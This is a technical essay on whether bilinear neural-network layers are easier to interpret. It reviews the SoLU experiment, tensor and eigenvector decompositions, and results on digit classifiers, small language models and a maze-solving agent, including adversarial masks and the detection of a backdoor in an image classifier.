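All these differences come from the missing threshold, which is a separate defect from a missing basis. A bilinear layer with many outputs has special hidden axes but no threshold. A radial activation that sets the whole hidden vector to zero whenever its length is below 1 has a threshold but no special axes. The two defects also need different remedies, because an interpreter without a basis has to search for directions to study, while one without a threshold already has the directions but finds every one of them slightly active.

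### The Softmax Linear Units experiment

Researchers have tested whether a different nonlinearity makes more neurons interpretable, though not with bilinear layers. The best-known test is from 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax converts the hidden values into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values receiving most of the total. Multiplying each value by its share therefore suppresses values that are small relative to the others. The vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature loses strength when it is spread over many neurons but not when it is concentrated in one, which should favor concentrated features during training.

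They trained pairs of language models, one with SoLU and one without, at five sizes from 1 to 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons from each model, 600 in total, and some of the authors evaluated them in random order without knowing which model each neuron came from. An evaluator spent one or two minutes per neuron on about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

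In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons marked interpretable rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer models it rose only from 33% to 42%, an increase of about five neurons in 60, which is small enough to be chance.

SoLU alone harmed performance as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a normalisation step after it, which rescales the hidden vector to a standard size, but they came to suspect that this step let the network restore the features that SoLU had shrunk. In an informal, unblinded check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words after the normalisation step than before it. The researchers warn that SoLU may make some features easier to interpret by hiding others, and that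 anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood everything. The normalisation step also complicates the comparison because a 16-layer model that had this step but not SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

The authors later added that they had become more pessimistic about the measure itself. The strongest activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is very active, and further experiments made them doubt that this indicates much about its weaker activations.

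With these reservations, the experiment supports the general idea behind premise 2, that the choice of nonlinearity affects how many units people can interpret. It doesn't show that privilege is the cause, because the hidden basis was privileged in both kinds of model. It also doesn't let us predict how interpretable bilinear layers are. Elhage and colleagues name three relevant properties of SoLU: strong units inhibit weak ones, activations are approximately sparse, and the function is superlinear, meaning that doubling the input more than doubles the output. Bilinear units are superlinear, since doubling the input quadruples the output, but they don't inhibit each other and aren't sparse in the same sense.

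### Other units to examine

Premise 3 is the weakest. A sparse autoencoder can supply units for any layer, but training one takes data and computation, so a critic may fairly say that it isn't equally cheap. Bilinear layers, however, also offer units that come directly from the weights. Pearce and colleagues choose an output direction, form its interaction matrix Q, and compute the eigenvectors of Q, perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … for which

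xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

where each number λ is the weight of one direction. This is a standard matrix computation and requires no activations. The directions don't interact with each other in producing that output, so one can examine them one at a time.

Eigenvectors are only a partial substitute for neurons. Each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors, up to 512 for a 512-dimensional input, whereas all outputs share one list of hidden units. The eigenvectors may also be polysemantic. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expected this to be worse in language models, where most features are absent from any given input. They imagined images in which each digit occupies only one quarter of the picture. A single eigenvector could then combine an unrelated pattern from each quarter, because the patterns would never appear together.

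Researchers can also still study the hidden units individually. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) interprets individual gated neurons by comparing their weight vectors, and the same comparison is possible in a bilinear layer. Premise 3 matters only if those units are harder to interpret than ordinary neurons.

### Single units in trained bilinear models

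There seems to be no published study of whether individual neurons are harder to interpret in bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues write down the formula for one hidden unit, but only as a step towards the interaction matrix, and then they study eigenvectors. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* trains a single bilinear layer on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and compares the layer's complete array of coefficients at different stages of training. The measure it uses is designed to give the same score whether one neuron or many implement a mechanism, so it can't show whether any neuron has a meaning of its own.

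A shortage of models to study may be one reason for the gap. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), anyone who wants a language model with bilinear layers has to train it from scratch. This is somewhat overstated, because Pearce, Dooms and Rigg reported turning TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, into a bilinear variant by further training. Researchers who work with bilinear layers probably also have little interest in the hidden units, since they chose the layers so they could do without those units.

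A direct test could use the blinded design of the SoLU experiment to compare models that differ only in the feed-forward layer. Evaluators would have to see weak activations as well as strong ones, with the examples separated by the signs of the two readings. Otherwise, they would count simple bilinear units as polysemantic.

Even if bilinear units proved hard to interpret, that would be a smaller loss than the argument implies. In the SoLU experiment, only about a third of the neurons in ordinary models passed a lenient test of interpretability. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that interpretable features are typically combinations of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Interpreting those features in an ordinary layer requires combining neurons anyway, and the activation function makes this harder.

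## The argument that the weights make the hidden basis irrelevant

Combining neurons is easier in a bilinear layer because the result always has an exact table of coefficients. Advocates conclude that an interpreter can read the table and ignore the hidden units. Sharkey worked out the algebra for this purpose, and Pearce and colleagues built their analysis methods on it.

### From hidden units to coefficients

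A hidden unit with rows w and v has the value (w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. The entry of the matrix wvᵀ in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ, the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ. For example, the unit with w = (1, 1) and v = (2, −2) has the matrix [[2, −2], [2, −2]], listed row by row, so its value is 2x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₁ − 2x₂². The two middle terms cancel, leaving 2x₁² − 2x₂².

Part of the matrix cancels in this way for any w and v. Every square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(M − Mᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, and xᵀAx must be zero. Only the symmetric part of wvᵀ, ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), affects the unit's value, and in the example it is [[2, 0], [0, −2]]. Replacing a matrix by its symmetric part, called symmetrisation, removes the arbitrary choice of which row to call the gate, because exchanging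 w and v only transposes wvᵀ. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) points out that symmetrising a layer after training does not change what it computes.

Sharkey stacks the matrices wvᵀ into a three-way array with one slice for each hidden unit. If we also multiply in the down-projection P, output k of the layer is

yₖ = Σₕ Pₖₕ (wₕ·x)(vₕ·x) = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, where Bₖᵢⱼ = ½ Σₕ Pₖₕ (wₕᵢvₕⱼ + vₕᵢwₕⱼ).

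The index h runs over the hidden units and appears only inside a sum, so the bilinear tensor B has one index for the output and two for the input but none for the hidden units. Similarly, the entries of a matrix product don't show how many columns the left-hand matrix had.

An interpreter often wants to explain the output along one direction u, such as the direction that raises the probability of a particular word. Multiplying each slice of B by the matching coordinate of u and adding the results gives the interaction matrix Q for that direction, and the output along u is xᵀQx. Equivalently, Q is the sum of the hidden units' symmetric matrices, each multiplied by u·p, the amount that the unit writes along u.

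Q is the only symmetric matrix that gives this output for every x. If f(x) is the output along u, then Qᵢᵢ is the value of f when coordinate i is 1 and all the others are 0. To get Qᵢⱼ for two different coordinates, we set both to 1 and the others to 0, subtract Qᵢᵢ and Qⱼⱼ from the value of f, and halve the result. Someone without access to the weights could fill in the whole tensor of a layer with 512 inputs by running it on 131,328 chosen inputs. So two bilinear layers have the same B exactly when they compute the same function.

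*When Are Two Networks the Same?* uses this fact, known as polarisation, to compare networks. It treats each network's coefficients as a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. After symmetrisation, the cosine is 1 only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

### One function, several hidden layers

The product x₁x₂ is the simplest example. Its interaction matrix is Q = [[0, ½], [½, 0]], because symmetrisation divides the coefficient 1 equally between x₁x₂ and x₂x₁. At least three different hidden layers compute it:

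| Hidden units | Output weights | Unit values at (3, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² | ¼ and −¼ | 16 and 4 | 3 |
| (x₁ + x₂)², x₁² and x₂² | ½, −½ and −½ | 16, 9 and 1 | 3 |

All three layers have the same Q, but neuron-by-neuron descriptions of them would differ, even in the number of parts.

To break Q into simpler pieces without returning to the hidden units, we can compute its eigenvectors. Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives ½ · (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives −½ · (1, −1). So these two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. After scaling them to length 1, we get

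x₁x₂ = ½ · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

At (3, 1) the two terms are 4 and −1, which add up to 3. They happen to equal the contributions of the two units in the second row of the table, but the calculation gives the same terms for all three layers.

Every bilinear unit splits in a similar way. The symmetric matrix of a single unit has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|), where |w| is the length of w. Unless w and v are parallel, one is positive and the other negative. If w and v are first scaled to length 1, the eigenvectors point along their sum and their difference.

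Eigenvectors give a standard form that doesn't depend on the hidden units, but that form may be harder to understand than a hidden unit that happens to have a simple meaning. Suppose x₁ measures whether a text is French and x₂ whether the current word is a verb. The single unit x₁x₂ is easy to describe as "French and a verb", while the eigenvectors express the same function as a difference between two squares.

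The three layers also respond differently when we edit their hidden units. Setting the only unit in the first row to zero makes the output always zero. Setting the second unit in the second row to zero raises the output at (3, 1) from 3 to 4. We can't predict these effects from Q, because it describes only how the output depends on the input. The hidden basis therefore still matters to anyone who wants to remove or alter neurons.

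### What to do with the tensor

Pearce and colleagues describe three procedures for analysing B. Which one an analyst can use depends on whether they already have meaningful features for the layer's inputs and outputs.

| Features available | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For inputs and outputs | Rewrite B in terms of the features | The strength of each pair of input features for each output feature |
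| For outputs only | Compute the eigenvectors of each Q | For each output feature, perpendicular input directions with positive or negative weights |
| None | Flatten B and compute its singular value decomposition | A ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix |

**Features at both ends.** Suppose the input is a sum of feature directions f₁, f₂, … with strengths a₁, a₂, …. Substituting this sum into xᵀQx gives one term for each pair of features:

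xᵀQx = Σᵦ꜀ aᵦa꜀ (fᵦᵀQf꜀),

where b and c each run over the features. The number in brackets is the interaction between two features, and it depends only on the weights and the chosen directions. The features don't have to be perpendicular, and there may be more of them than dimensions. For x₁x₂, take the features f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (1, 1), and write the input (3, 1) as 2f₁ + f₃. The interaction of f₁ with itself is 0, that of f₃ with itself is 1, and that of f₁ with f₃ is ½. The output is 2² · 0 + 1² · 1 + 2 · (2 · 1 · ½) = 3. Writing the same input as 3f₁ + f₂ also gives 3, but then the whole output comes from the interaction of f₁ with f₂. The rewriting is exact for both sets of strengths, so its exactness is no help in deciding which features are the right ones.

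In language models, Pearce and colleagues take the features from sparse autoencoders. For each output feature, they use the direction with which the autoencoder detects it, so that the sum over pairs of input features predicts how strongly the autoencoder will activate it. Their smallest language model has 512-dimensional vectors, and its autoencoders have 2,048 features, of which 30 are active at a time. Each output feature has about 2.1 million possible pairs of input features, counting each feature's pair with itself, but only 465 of them contribute for any given input. One remaining source of error is the part of the input that the autoencoder misses, which also passes through the layer and interacts with itself and with every active feature.

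**Output features only.** Here the analyst applies the eigenvector calculation from the example to each output feature, and can start with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. Keeping the k eigenvalues of largest absolute value gives the best rank-k approximation to Q, measured by the squared errors in its entries. It does not necessarily give the best approximation to the layer's output on real data, because a direction with a large eigenvalue contributes little if the inputs rarely point along it.

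Eigenvectors also depend on a choice of scale. If we measure x₁ in units half as large, so that its numerical value doubles, and repeat the calculation, we obtain

x₁x₂ = ⅛(2x₁ + x₂)² − ⅛(2x₁ − x₂)²,

written here in the original units. At (3, 1) this is 49/8 − 25/8, which is again 3. A change of scale can't alter the number of positive and negative squares, but it can alter the directions. Even with a fixed scale, equal eigenvalues leave the directions undetermined: for x₁² + x₂², any two perpendicular directions in the plane will do.

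**No features.** The third procedure is a form of higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey had suggested as one way to study the tensor. It writes the coefficients for each output coordinate as a single row, which turns B into a matrix with one row per output. The singular value decomposition of this matrix is a sum of terms, each made up of an output direction, an interaction matrix and a positive number that measures the term's size. The analyst can then compute the eigenvectors of each interaction matrix as before.

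Suppose a layer has the outputs 3x₁x₂ and 4x₁x₂. Analysing them separately would give the same two eigenvectors twice. The singular value decomposition gives a single term, with output direction (0.6, 0.8) and an interaction matrix proportional to that of x₁x₂, which shows that the outputs share one computation. Pearce and colleagues tried the procedure on a digit classifier and found the results no more interpretable than those from analysing each digit separately, though they expect it to be more useful, and to need more computation, when there are many outputs.

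### Biases

So far every term has been a product of two input coordinates, but layers may also add biases to their two projections. A unit with biases b and c expands to

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + c(w·x) + b(v·x) + bc.

Pearce and colleagues call the parts of this expression the interaction, linear and constant terms. To fit them all into one matrix, we put a 1 in front of the input, so that x becomes (1, x₁, x₂, …), and treat the biases as the weights on that extra coordinate. The unit (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2), for example, equals x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + x₂ + 2. Its matrix is

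[[2, 1, ½], [1, 0, ½], [½, ½, 0]].

The top left entry of the larger matrix is the constant term. Half of each linear coefficient is in the rest of the first row and half is in the rest of the first column, and the remaining block is the Q of the layer without biases. An eigenvector of the larger matrix also has a component v₀ for the constant input, so its term is λ(v₀ + v·x)² instead of λ(v·x)².

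Biases matter more when layers follow one another directly, without a residual stream. Dooms and colleagues note that in this case, L layers without biases can produce only terms of degree exactly 2ᴸ, so three layers produce only products of eight input coordinates. Adding biases through the constant input makes every lower degree possible too. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and saw no loss in performance. The exception was an image task with a yes-or-no answer, where the model had to learn a threshold.

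### Pairs of features and larger groups

Sharkey explains the advantage over ordinary layers by distinguishing degrees of nonlinearity. In a *linear* layer, each input feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. In an *additively pairwise nonlinear* layer, a feature's contribution depends on which others are present, but it is a sum of separate effects, one for each of those other features. In a *fully nonlinear* layer, the contribution depends on all the active features jointly and can't be split into such a sum. Expanding xᵀQx over pairs of features shows that a bilinear layer is additively pairwise nonlinear, whatever features one chooses.

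Pairwise interactions between features do not fully describe a ReLU layer, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a hidden unit has weights of 1 on features A and B and −1 on feature C. It adds the weights of the features present to get z, then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A and B alone each give an output of 1, and C alone gives 0. The extra effect of a pair is its output minus the two separate outputs, which is 0 for A and B and −1 for each pair that includes C. If all interactions were pairwise, these six numbers would add up to the output when all three features are present. Their sum is 0, but the actual output is 1.

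| | max(0, z) | z² |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 |
| C alone | 0 | 1 |
| Extra effect of A with B | 0 | 2 |
| Extra effect of A with C | −1 | −2 |
| Extra effect of B with C | −1 | −2 |
| Sum of the rows above | 0 | 1 |
| Actual value with A, B and C | 1 | 1 |

The sum is correct for the squared unit, which is a bilinear unit with w = v, but wrong for the ReLU unit, because C can cancel A or B but not both at once. For the ReLU unit, knowing the effect of every pair is therefore not enough to predict the effect of three features. With 30 active features, a pairwise account needs 465 terms. An account of a fully nonlinear layer may need a separate value for each of about a billion subsets, even if every feature is either absent or present at one fixed strength.

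The hidden units of a ReLU layer are also visible in the function it computes. Each unit switches on or off where w·x = 0, or at a shifted boundary if it has a bias, and the slope of the layer's output changes abruptly there unless other units cancel the change. Between these boundaries the layer is linear and easy to rewrite, but describing the boundaries requires stating the vectors w. A quadratic function has no such boundaries, so one can describe it without mentioning its hidden units.

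Smooth activation functions such as Swish have no abrupt boundaries either, but they still produce interactions among three or more features. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that the three matrices of such a gated layer can be stacked into a three-way array, but that one axis only numbers the matrices and plays no part in running the layer. The review says that a layer with a nonlinear activation has no counterpart to B. Strictly, this holds only for activations that are not polynomials, since a layer that cubes its readings also has an exact array of coefficients, with three input indices instead of two.

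Sharkey also applies the pairwise expansion to a one-block transformer, where the input to the feed-forward layer is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of the attention heads, which operate separately. These parts can take the place of features. With eight heads there are nine parts and 45 pairs, and the formula gives each pair's combined effect on the output. The attention heads remain nonlinear because each uses a softmax to weight earlier tokens. The formula also leaves out the normalisation that most models apply to the layer's input. With normalisation, the output is quadratic in the normalised vector but not in the original one.

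A single bilinear layer is simple, but it can't compute an interaction among three features. The ReLU unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) computes the logical AND of three features exactly. Any quadratic function, even with biases, is off by at least ⅛ on at least one of the eight combinations of present and absent features. A bilinear network needs a second layer to compute this AND, and the combined coefficients of two layers no longer form a simple table of feature pairs.

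### How short and how meaningful the description is

The algebra proves that one can describe exactly what a bilinear layer computes without mentioning its hidden units, and that layers with the same function have the same description. The hidden basis is therefore irrelevant to which function the layer computes, but the algebra doesn't establish two other properties that an interpreter needs.

The tensor is an exact description of the layer, but it can be much larger than the weights. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the tensor has about 21 times as many separate coefficients as the layer has weights. If the hidden layer stays four times as wide as the input, the ratio grows in proportion to the width, reaching about 170 with 4,096 inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* explains that the hidden units decompose the tensor into a sum of simple products. A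 sum this compact can't produce every possible tensor, which is why Dooms and colleagues describe a bilinear layer as less expressive than a full bilinear map. Even the similarity measure that ignores the hidden basis uses it for efficiency, taking dot products between the weight vectors of the two networks' hidden units to avoid writing out the full tensors.

Considering only one output direction reduces the number of coefficients to 131,328. Computing the eigenvectors doesn't reduce it further, because specifying 512 eigenvalues and 512 perpendicular directions takes just as many independent numbers. The description becomes shorter only if most eigenvalues are small enough to drop, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. Each hidden unit can contribute two nonzero eigenvalues, so 2,048 units are more than enough to give Q the maximum of 512. Whether a few eigenvalues dominate depends on what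 the layer has learned, so the case for bilinear layers needs evidence from trained models.

The derivation works equally well for a layer with random weights, which also has an exact tensor and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors for every output direction. The method's exactness is therefore not evidence that a trained layer's eigenvectors correspond to anything a person would recognise. An analyst also still has to choose directions at the layer's output, and often at its input, so the argument removes the need for a meaningful basis only for the hidden units.

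## What has been read from the weights of trained bilinear models

In May 2023, the month of his note on bilinear layers, Sharkey wrote in *fundamental vs applied mechanistic interpretability research* that he was "not confident at all" about them. He thought they might make a network's structure easier to analyse mathematically but had not yet produced any empirical successes in interpretability. He called dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, one of his main bets.

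Researchers have since looked for such successes in image classifiers, small language models and an agent that plays simple video games. Thomas Dooms or Alice Rigg co-wrote all the main studies, so the findings have little independent confirmation.

### Pictures of digits

The simplest of these models classify images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Each model has an embedding matrix, which turns the pixels into a vector, then one bilinear layer, then an unembedding matrix with one output direction per class. Without using any data, Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for each digit's output direction and used the embedding weights to convert each eigenvector into an image, with one number per pixel.

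Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors, which count against a digit, were less intuitive but generally picked out something a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve in the top right. In the clothing model, the main eigenvectors responded to edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs. These descriptions are the researchers' own impressions. Unlike the SoLU experiment, this study didn't use blinded evaluators.

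Looking at a single eigenvector can also mislead. In their 2024 workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to images of 4s. The first negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so they expected the two to cancel on 4s. Eigenvectors don't interact in the formula, but an interpreter still has to add up their contributions to know what the layer will do. In the later paper, the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 responded about equally to one badly drawn 5. The model classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors counted against 5 much less than against the other digits.

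The workshop paper also tested how many eigenvectors the classifier needs. In a model with 300-dimensional vectors, keeping only 10 eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. This confirms that a short description can be accurate, which the algebra alone did not guarantee. Dooms and colleagues point out that MNIST is an easy test, since even linear models can solve it. They turned to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers on which a linear model reaches only 23% accuracy. Their three-layer bilinear model reached 85.4%, and they could remove about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy.

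The eigenvectors were similar across training runs. When Pearce and colleagues trained five MNIST models of each size from different starting points, the first eigenvectors for each digit had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the size. (Identical directions have a cosine of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.) In the workshop paper, they compared each eigenvector with its best match instead of the one of the same rank, and found similarities of around 0.9 for roughly the first five per digit. Even the eigenvectors of a 30-dimensional model had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 to those of the 300-dimensional model.

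Eigenvectors depend only on the function the layer computes, so their stability is evidence that training finds similar functions, not that the hidden units are unstable. Pearce and colleagues didn't report how well the hidden units of their classifiers matched. Brown and colleagues found a poor match between neurons in separately trained image classifiers, but those networks were much larger and had activation functions, so the finding may not apply to Pearce and colleagues' classifiers.

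### The effect of regularisation

Without regularisation, the pictures were much harder to interpret because they were noisy and had large values near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. The workshop paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning the model had learned accidental features of its training images. Adding random noise to the input of every layer during training removed the large edge values and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed more of the fine-grained noise but lowered accuracy. Combining the two methods gave the same accuracy as training without regularisation.

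Two models can perform equally well but differ greatly in how legible their eigenvectors are. The bilinear architecture allows an exact description, but whether a person can recognise anything in it depends partly on how the model was trained. Not every kind of regularisation helps. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had little effect. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels made the eigenvectors look smoother but didn't stop the overfitting, and it split some patterns into several eigenvectors for different positions.

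The later paper contradicts itself about whether noise makes the description shorter. The main text says that more input noise lowers the rank, meaning that fewer eigenvalues matter. An appendix measures the effective number of eigenvalues as

(|λ₁| + |λ₂| + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

which is 4 for four equal eigenvalues but only about 1.6 for the values 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. By this measure, noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. The appendix is the better guide because it reports a measurement, whereas the main text describes a visual impression. Noise then seems to make each picture cleaner but leave the interpreter with more pictures to look at.

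### A hidden rule, adversarial masks and a backdoor

Pictures that look like digits may satisfy an interpreter even if they don't describe the model correctly. Three experiments are a better test because each has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged researchers to find the rule behind the training labels of a trained MNIST classifier. The label was "true" for images that resembled either one picture of a 1 or its negative (each pixel value p replaced by 1 − p). Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge with a combination of methods, but they needed the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a new classifier with a bilinear layer on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs into eigenvectors. One positive eigenvalue dominated, and its eigenvector showed the target picture.

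The result is correct, but the task suits the method almost ideally. In a two-pixel image, for example, the target might be (1, 0) and its negative (0, 1). Along the direction (1, −1), these give readings of 1 and −1, which both square to 1, while a uniform grey image (½, ½) gives 0. A single squared reading therefore expresses the rule almost perfectly. The researchers also knew the rule in advance. Although they solved Casper's task, they didn't solve his challenge, because their method doesn't work on his original network.

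Adversarial masks, which are fixed patterns that make a classifier fail when added to an image, are a more demanding test. Suppose we want the classifier to mistake images for a 3. Adding an eigenvector v for the digit 3 would also activate overlapping eigenvectors for other digits. Pearce and colleagues therefore took the ten leading positive eigenvectors and computed a mask m that has a dot product of 1 with v and 0 with the other nine. Adding s·m to an image x changes the contribution of v from λ(v·x)² to λ(v·x + s)² and leaves the other nine contributions unchanged.

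They built these masks without running the model. The masks for 3 didn't look like a 3, but they lowered accuracy and raised the share of images classified as 3 by clearly more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, even though training with noise had made the classifier more robust. For a classifier trained without noise, they confined the mask to the edge of the image, where they had seen signs of overfitting in the eigenvectors, and the mask again caused errors. They did use data to choose the edge pixels, which were active in fewer than 1% of images. Here, reading the weights led to a prediction about the model's behaviour that could have turned out wrong. Shuffled masks are a weak comparison, though. Attacks that follow a model's gradient also work on ordinary networks, and the paper doesn't report how the masks compare with them.

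The third experiment, from *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, concerns a backdoor, a learned rule that changes the output only when a certain trigger is present. The researchers trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on SVHN, then continued training with a small black diamond on 10% of the images, which they labelled 9. The resulting model classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9s and still had 81% accuracy on clean test images. They then compared saved copies of the model from before and after the backdoor. Each score below is the average similarity of copies from the same period minus that of copies from different periods, so a high score means the measure separates the two periods well.

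| What the researchers compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| All coefficients of the quadratic function | 0.24 |
| Coefficients for the output 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure works best but requires knowing the trigger. The coefficients reveal the change without any images and show which output changed, but the method requires an earlier copy of the model for comparison and doesn't show what the trigger looks like. In a related experiment, the researchers added 9s to the training images, removed them and added them again. The coefficients for the output 9 fell into two groups, according to whether 9s were in the training set at the time. The researchers concede that they demonstrate how to detect changes more thoroughly than how to identify the components responsible.

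### Word pairs in a one-layer language model

Language models are harder to interpret because their eigenvectors can't be viewed as images. The workshop paper started with a model whose inputs already have names, a one-block transformer with 22 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One can therefore look up the coefficient for a combination of an earlier word copied by an attention head, the current word and the next word.

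Pearce and colleagues did this for the quotation mark, which in these stories only opens or closes speech. In one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights combined an earlier verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" with a comma or colon as the current token, so the rule can be read almost directly from the weights. The coefficients for a token paired with itself were less clear, and some large ones joined unrelated words. The researchers suspect the cause is noise or the difficulty of fitting so many word pairs into a layer of limited rank.

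They also computed eigenvectors for the word "swim". At first these mostly reflected grammatical patterns that apply to any verb, so they subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs. One positive eigenvector then responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The largest positive eigenvector mixed two contexts, the phrase "love to" and putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit".

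The researchers computed these eigenvectors from the weights but interpreted them by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly, as people do with neurons. Those texts can make an eigenvector look simpler than it is, just as they can for a neuron.

### The "not good" circuit

In deeper models the inputs to a layer no longer correspond to known words, so Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders instead. Their best-known example is an output feature in the fourth layer of a six-layer TinyStories model with about 33 million parameters. This feature, which they called the *not-good* feature, was active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", and made the model more likely to continue with "good", "safe" or "nice". Another feature did the same for "bad", "hurt" and "sad", and its output direction was almost exactly opposite, with a cosine of −0.975.

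The interaction matrix shows how the layer computes the not-good feature. Its strongest entries pair features for negation words with features that predict words of negative sentiment. Features in both groups have almost no interaction with themselves. A gloomy passage or the word "not" therefore has little effect alone, but together they activate the feature, and the prediction flips from "bad" to "good". In a later summary, *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls this an AND operation. The only positive-sentiment feature among the strongest interactions has the opposite sign.

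The eigenvalues describe the same mechanism. Two of them stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. In an idealised version, a sentiment feature of strength a contributes equally to the readings along both eigenvectors, while a negation feature of strength b contributes b to one and −b to the other. The output is then

0.62(a + b)² − 0.66(a − b)² = 2.56ab − 0.04(a² + b²).

The output is −0.04 if only one of the features is present at strength 1, and 2.48 if both are. The two squares almost cancel, leaving mostly the product ab, which is large only when both features are present.

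Some of the evidence comes from outside the autoencoder. In a plot of the input features against the two eigenvectors, the groups lined up with directions whose meaning was already known. One was the difference between the model's output directions for "bad" and "good", and another was the layer's input for a text containing only the word "not".

The two eigenvectors are far from a complete account of the feature, though. The activation they predict has a correlation of 0.66 with the real one, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit to the prediction explains about 44% and 58% of the variation. The paper describes the circuit as cherry-picked, so the example shows that such mechanisms can exist in a bilinear model but not how common they are. The paper also doesn't report testing whether the model stops predicting "good" when the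 interactions are deleted. The full matrix would reproduce the layer's output exactly, but it would make the circuit too complicated for people to follow.

### Features in larger language models

Pearce and colleagues also tested a wider set of autoencoder features, which partly makes up for the hand-picked example. They used the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text from the FineWeb dataset, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 335 million parameters. In each model, they took a layer about two thirds of the way through and compared each feature's actual activation with the prediction from its largest eigenvectors.

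The average correlation was around 0.65 with a single eigenvector and rose steadily with each one added. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. This is surprisingly good for a matrix that could need hundreds of eigenvectors, and the result held in a model ten times the size of the one with the "not good" circuit.

These figures cover only the inputs on which a feature was active. The researchers made this restriction because they considered large activations more meaningful, and they report that correlations are generally lower when features are inactive. The high correlations are therefore little evidence that an interpreter could predict when a feature will stay off, which also matters. The results also depend heavily on how long the autoencoder trained. In a separate series on the largest model, the average correlation for two eigenvectors ranged from 0.17 to 0.59.

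The survey measured how many directions the layer uses for a feature, not whether a person could say what those directions represent, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the eigenvectors are meaningful. Pearce and colleagues claim only that low rank might make interpretation easier.

### A maze-solving agent

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, applied the method to agents that learn by trial and error. They took a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and replaced each filter followed by ReLU with the product of two filters. They trained both versions on four ProcGen video games. The bilinear agent did as well as the ReLU agent, and sometimes better.

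In one of the games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's activations, to detect cheese at one position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without cheese. They then split the probe's weights into components and decomposed an earlier bilinear layer along the largest one. The leading positive filter responded to many patterns but most strongly to the cheese, and the leading negative filter suppressed the other patterns, so the two have to be interpreted together, as with the digit 1.

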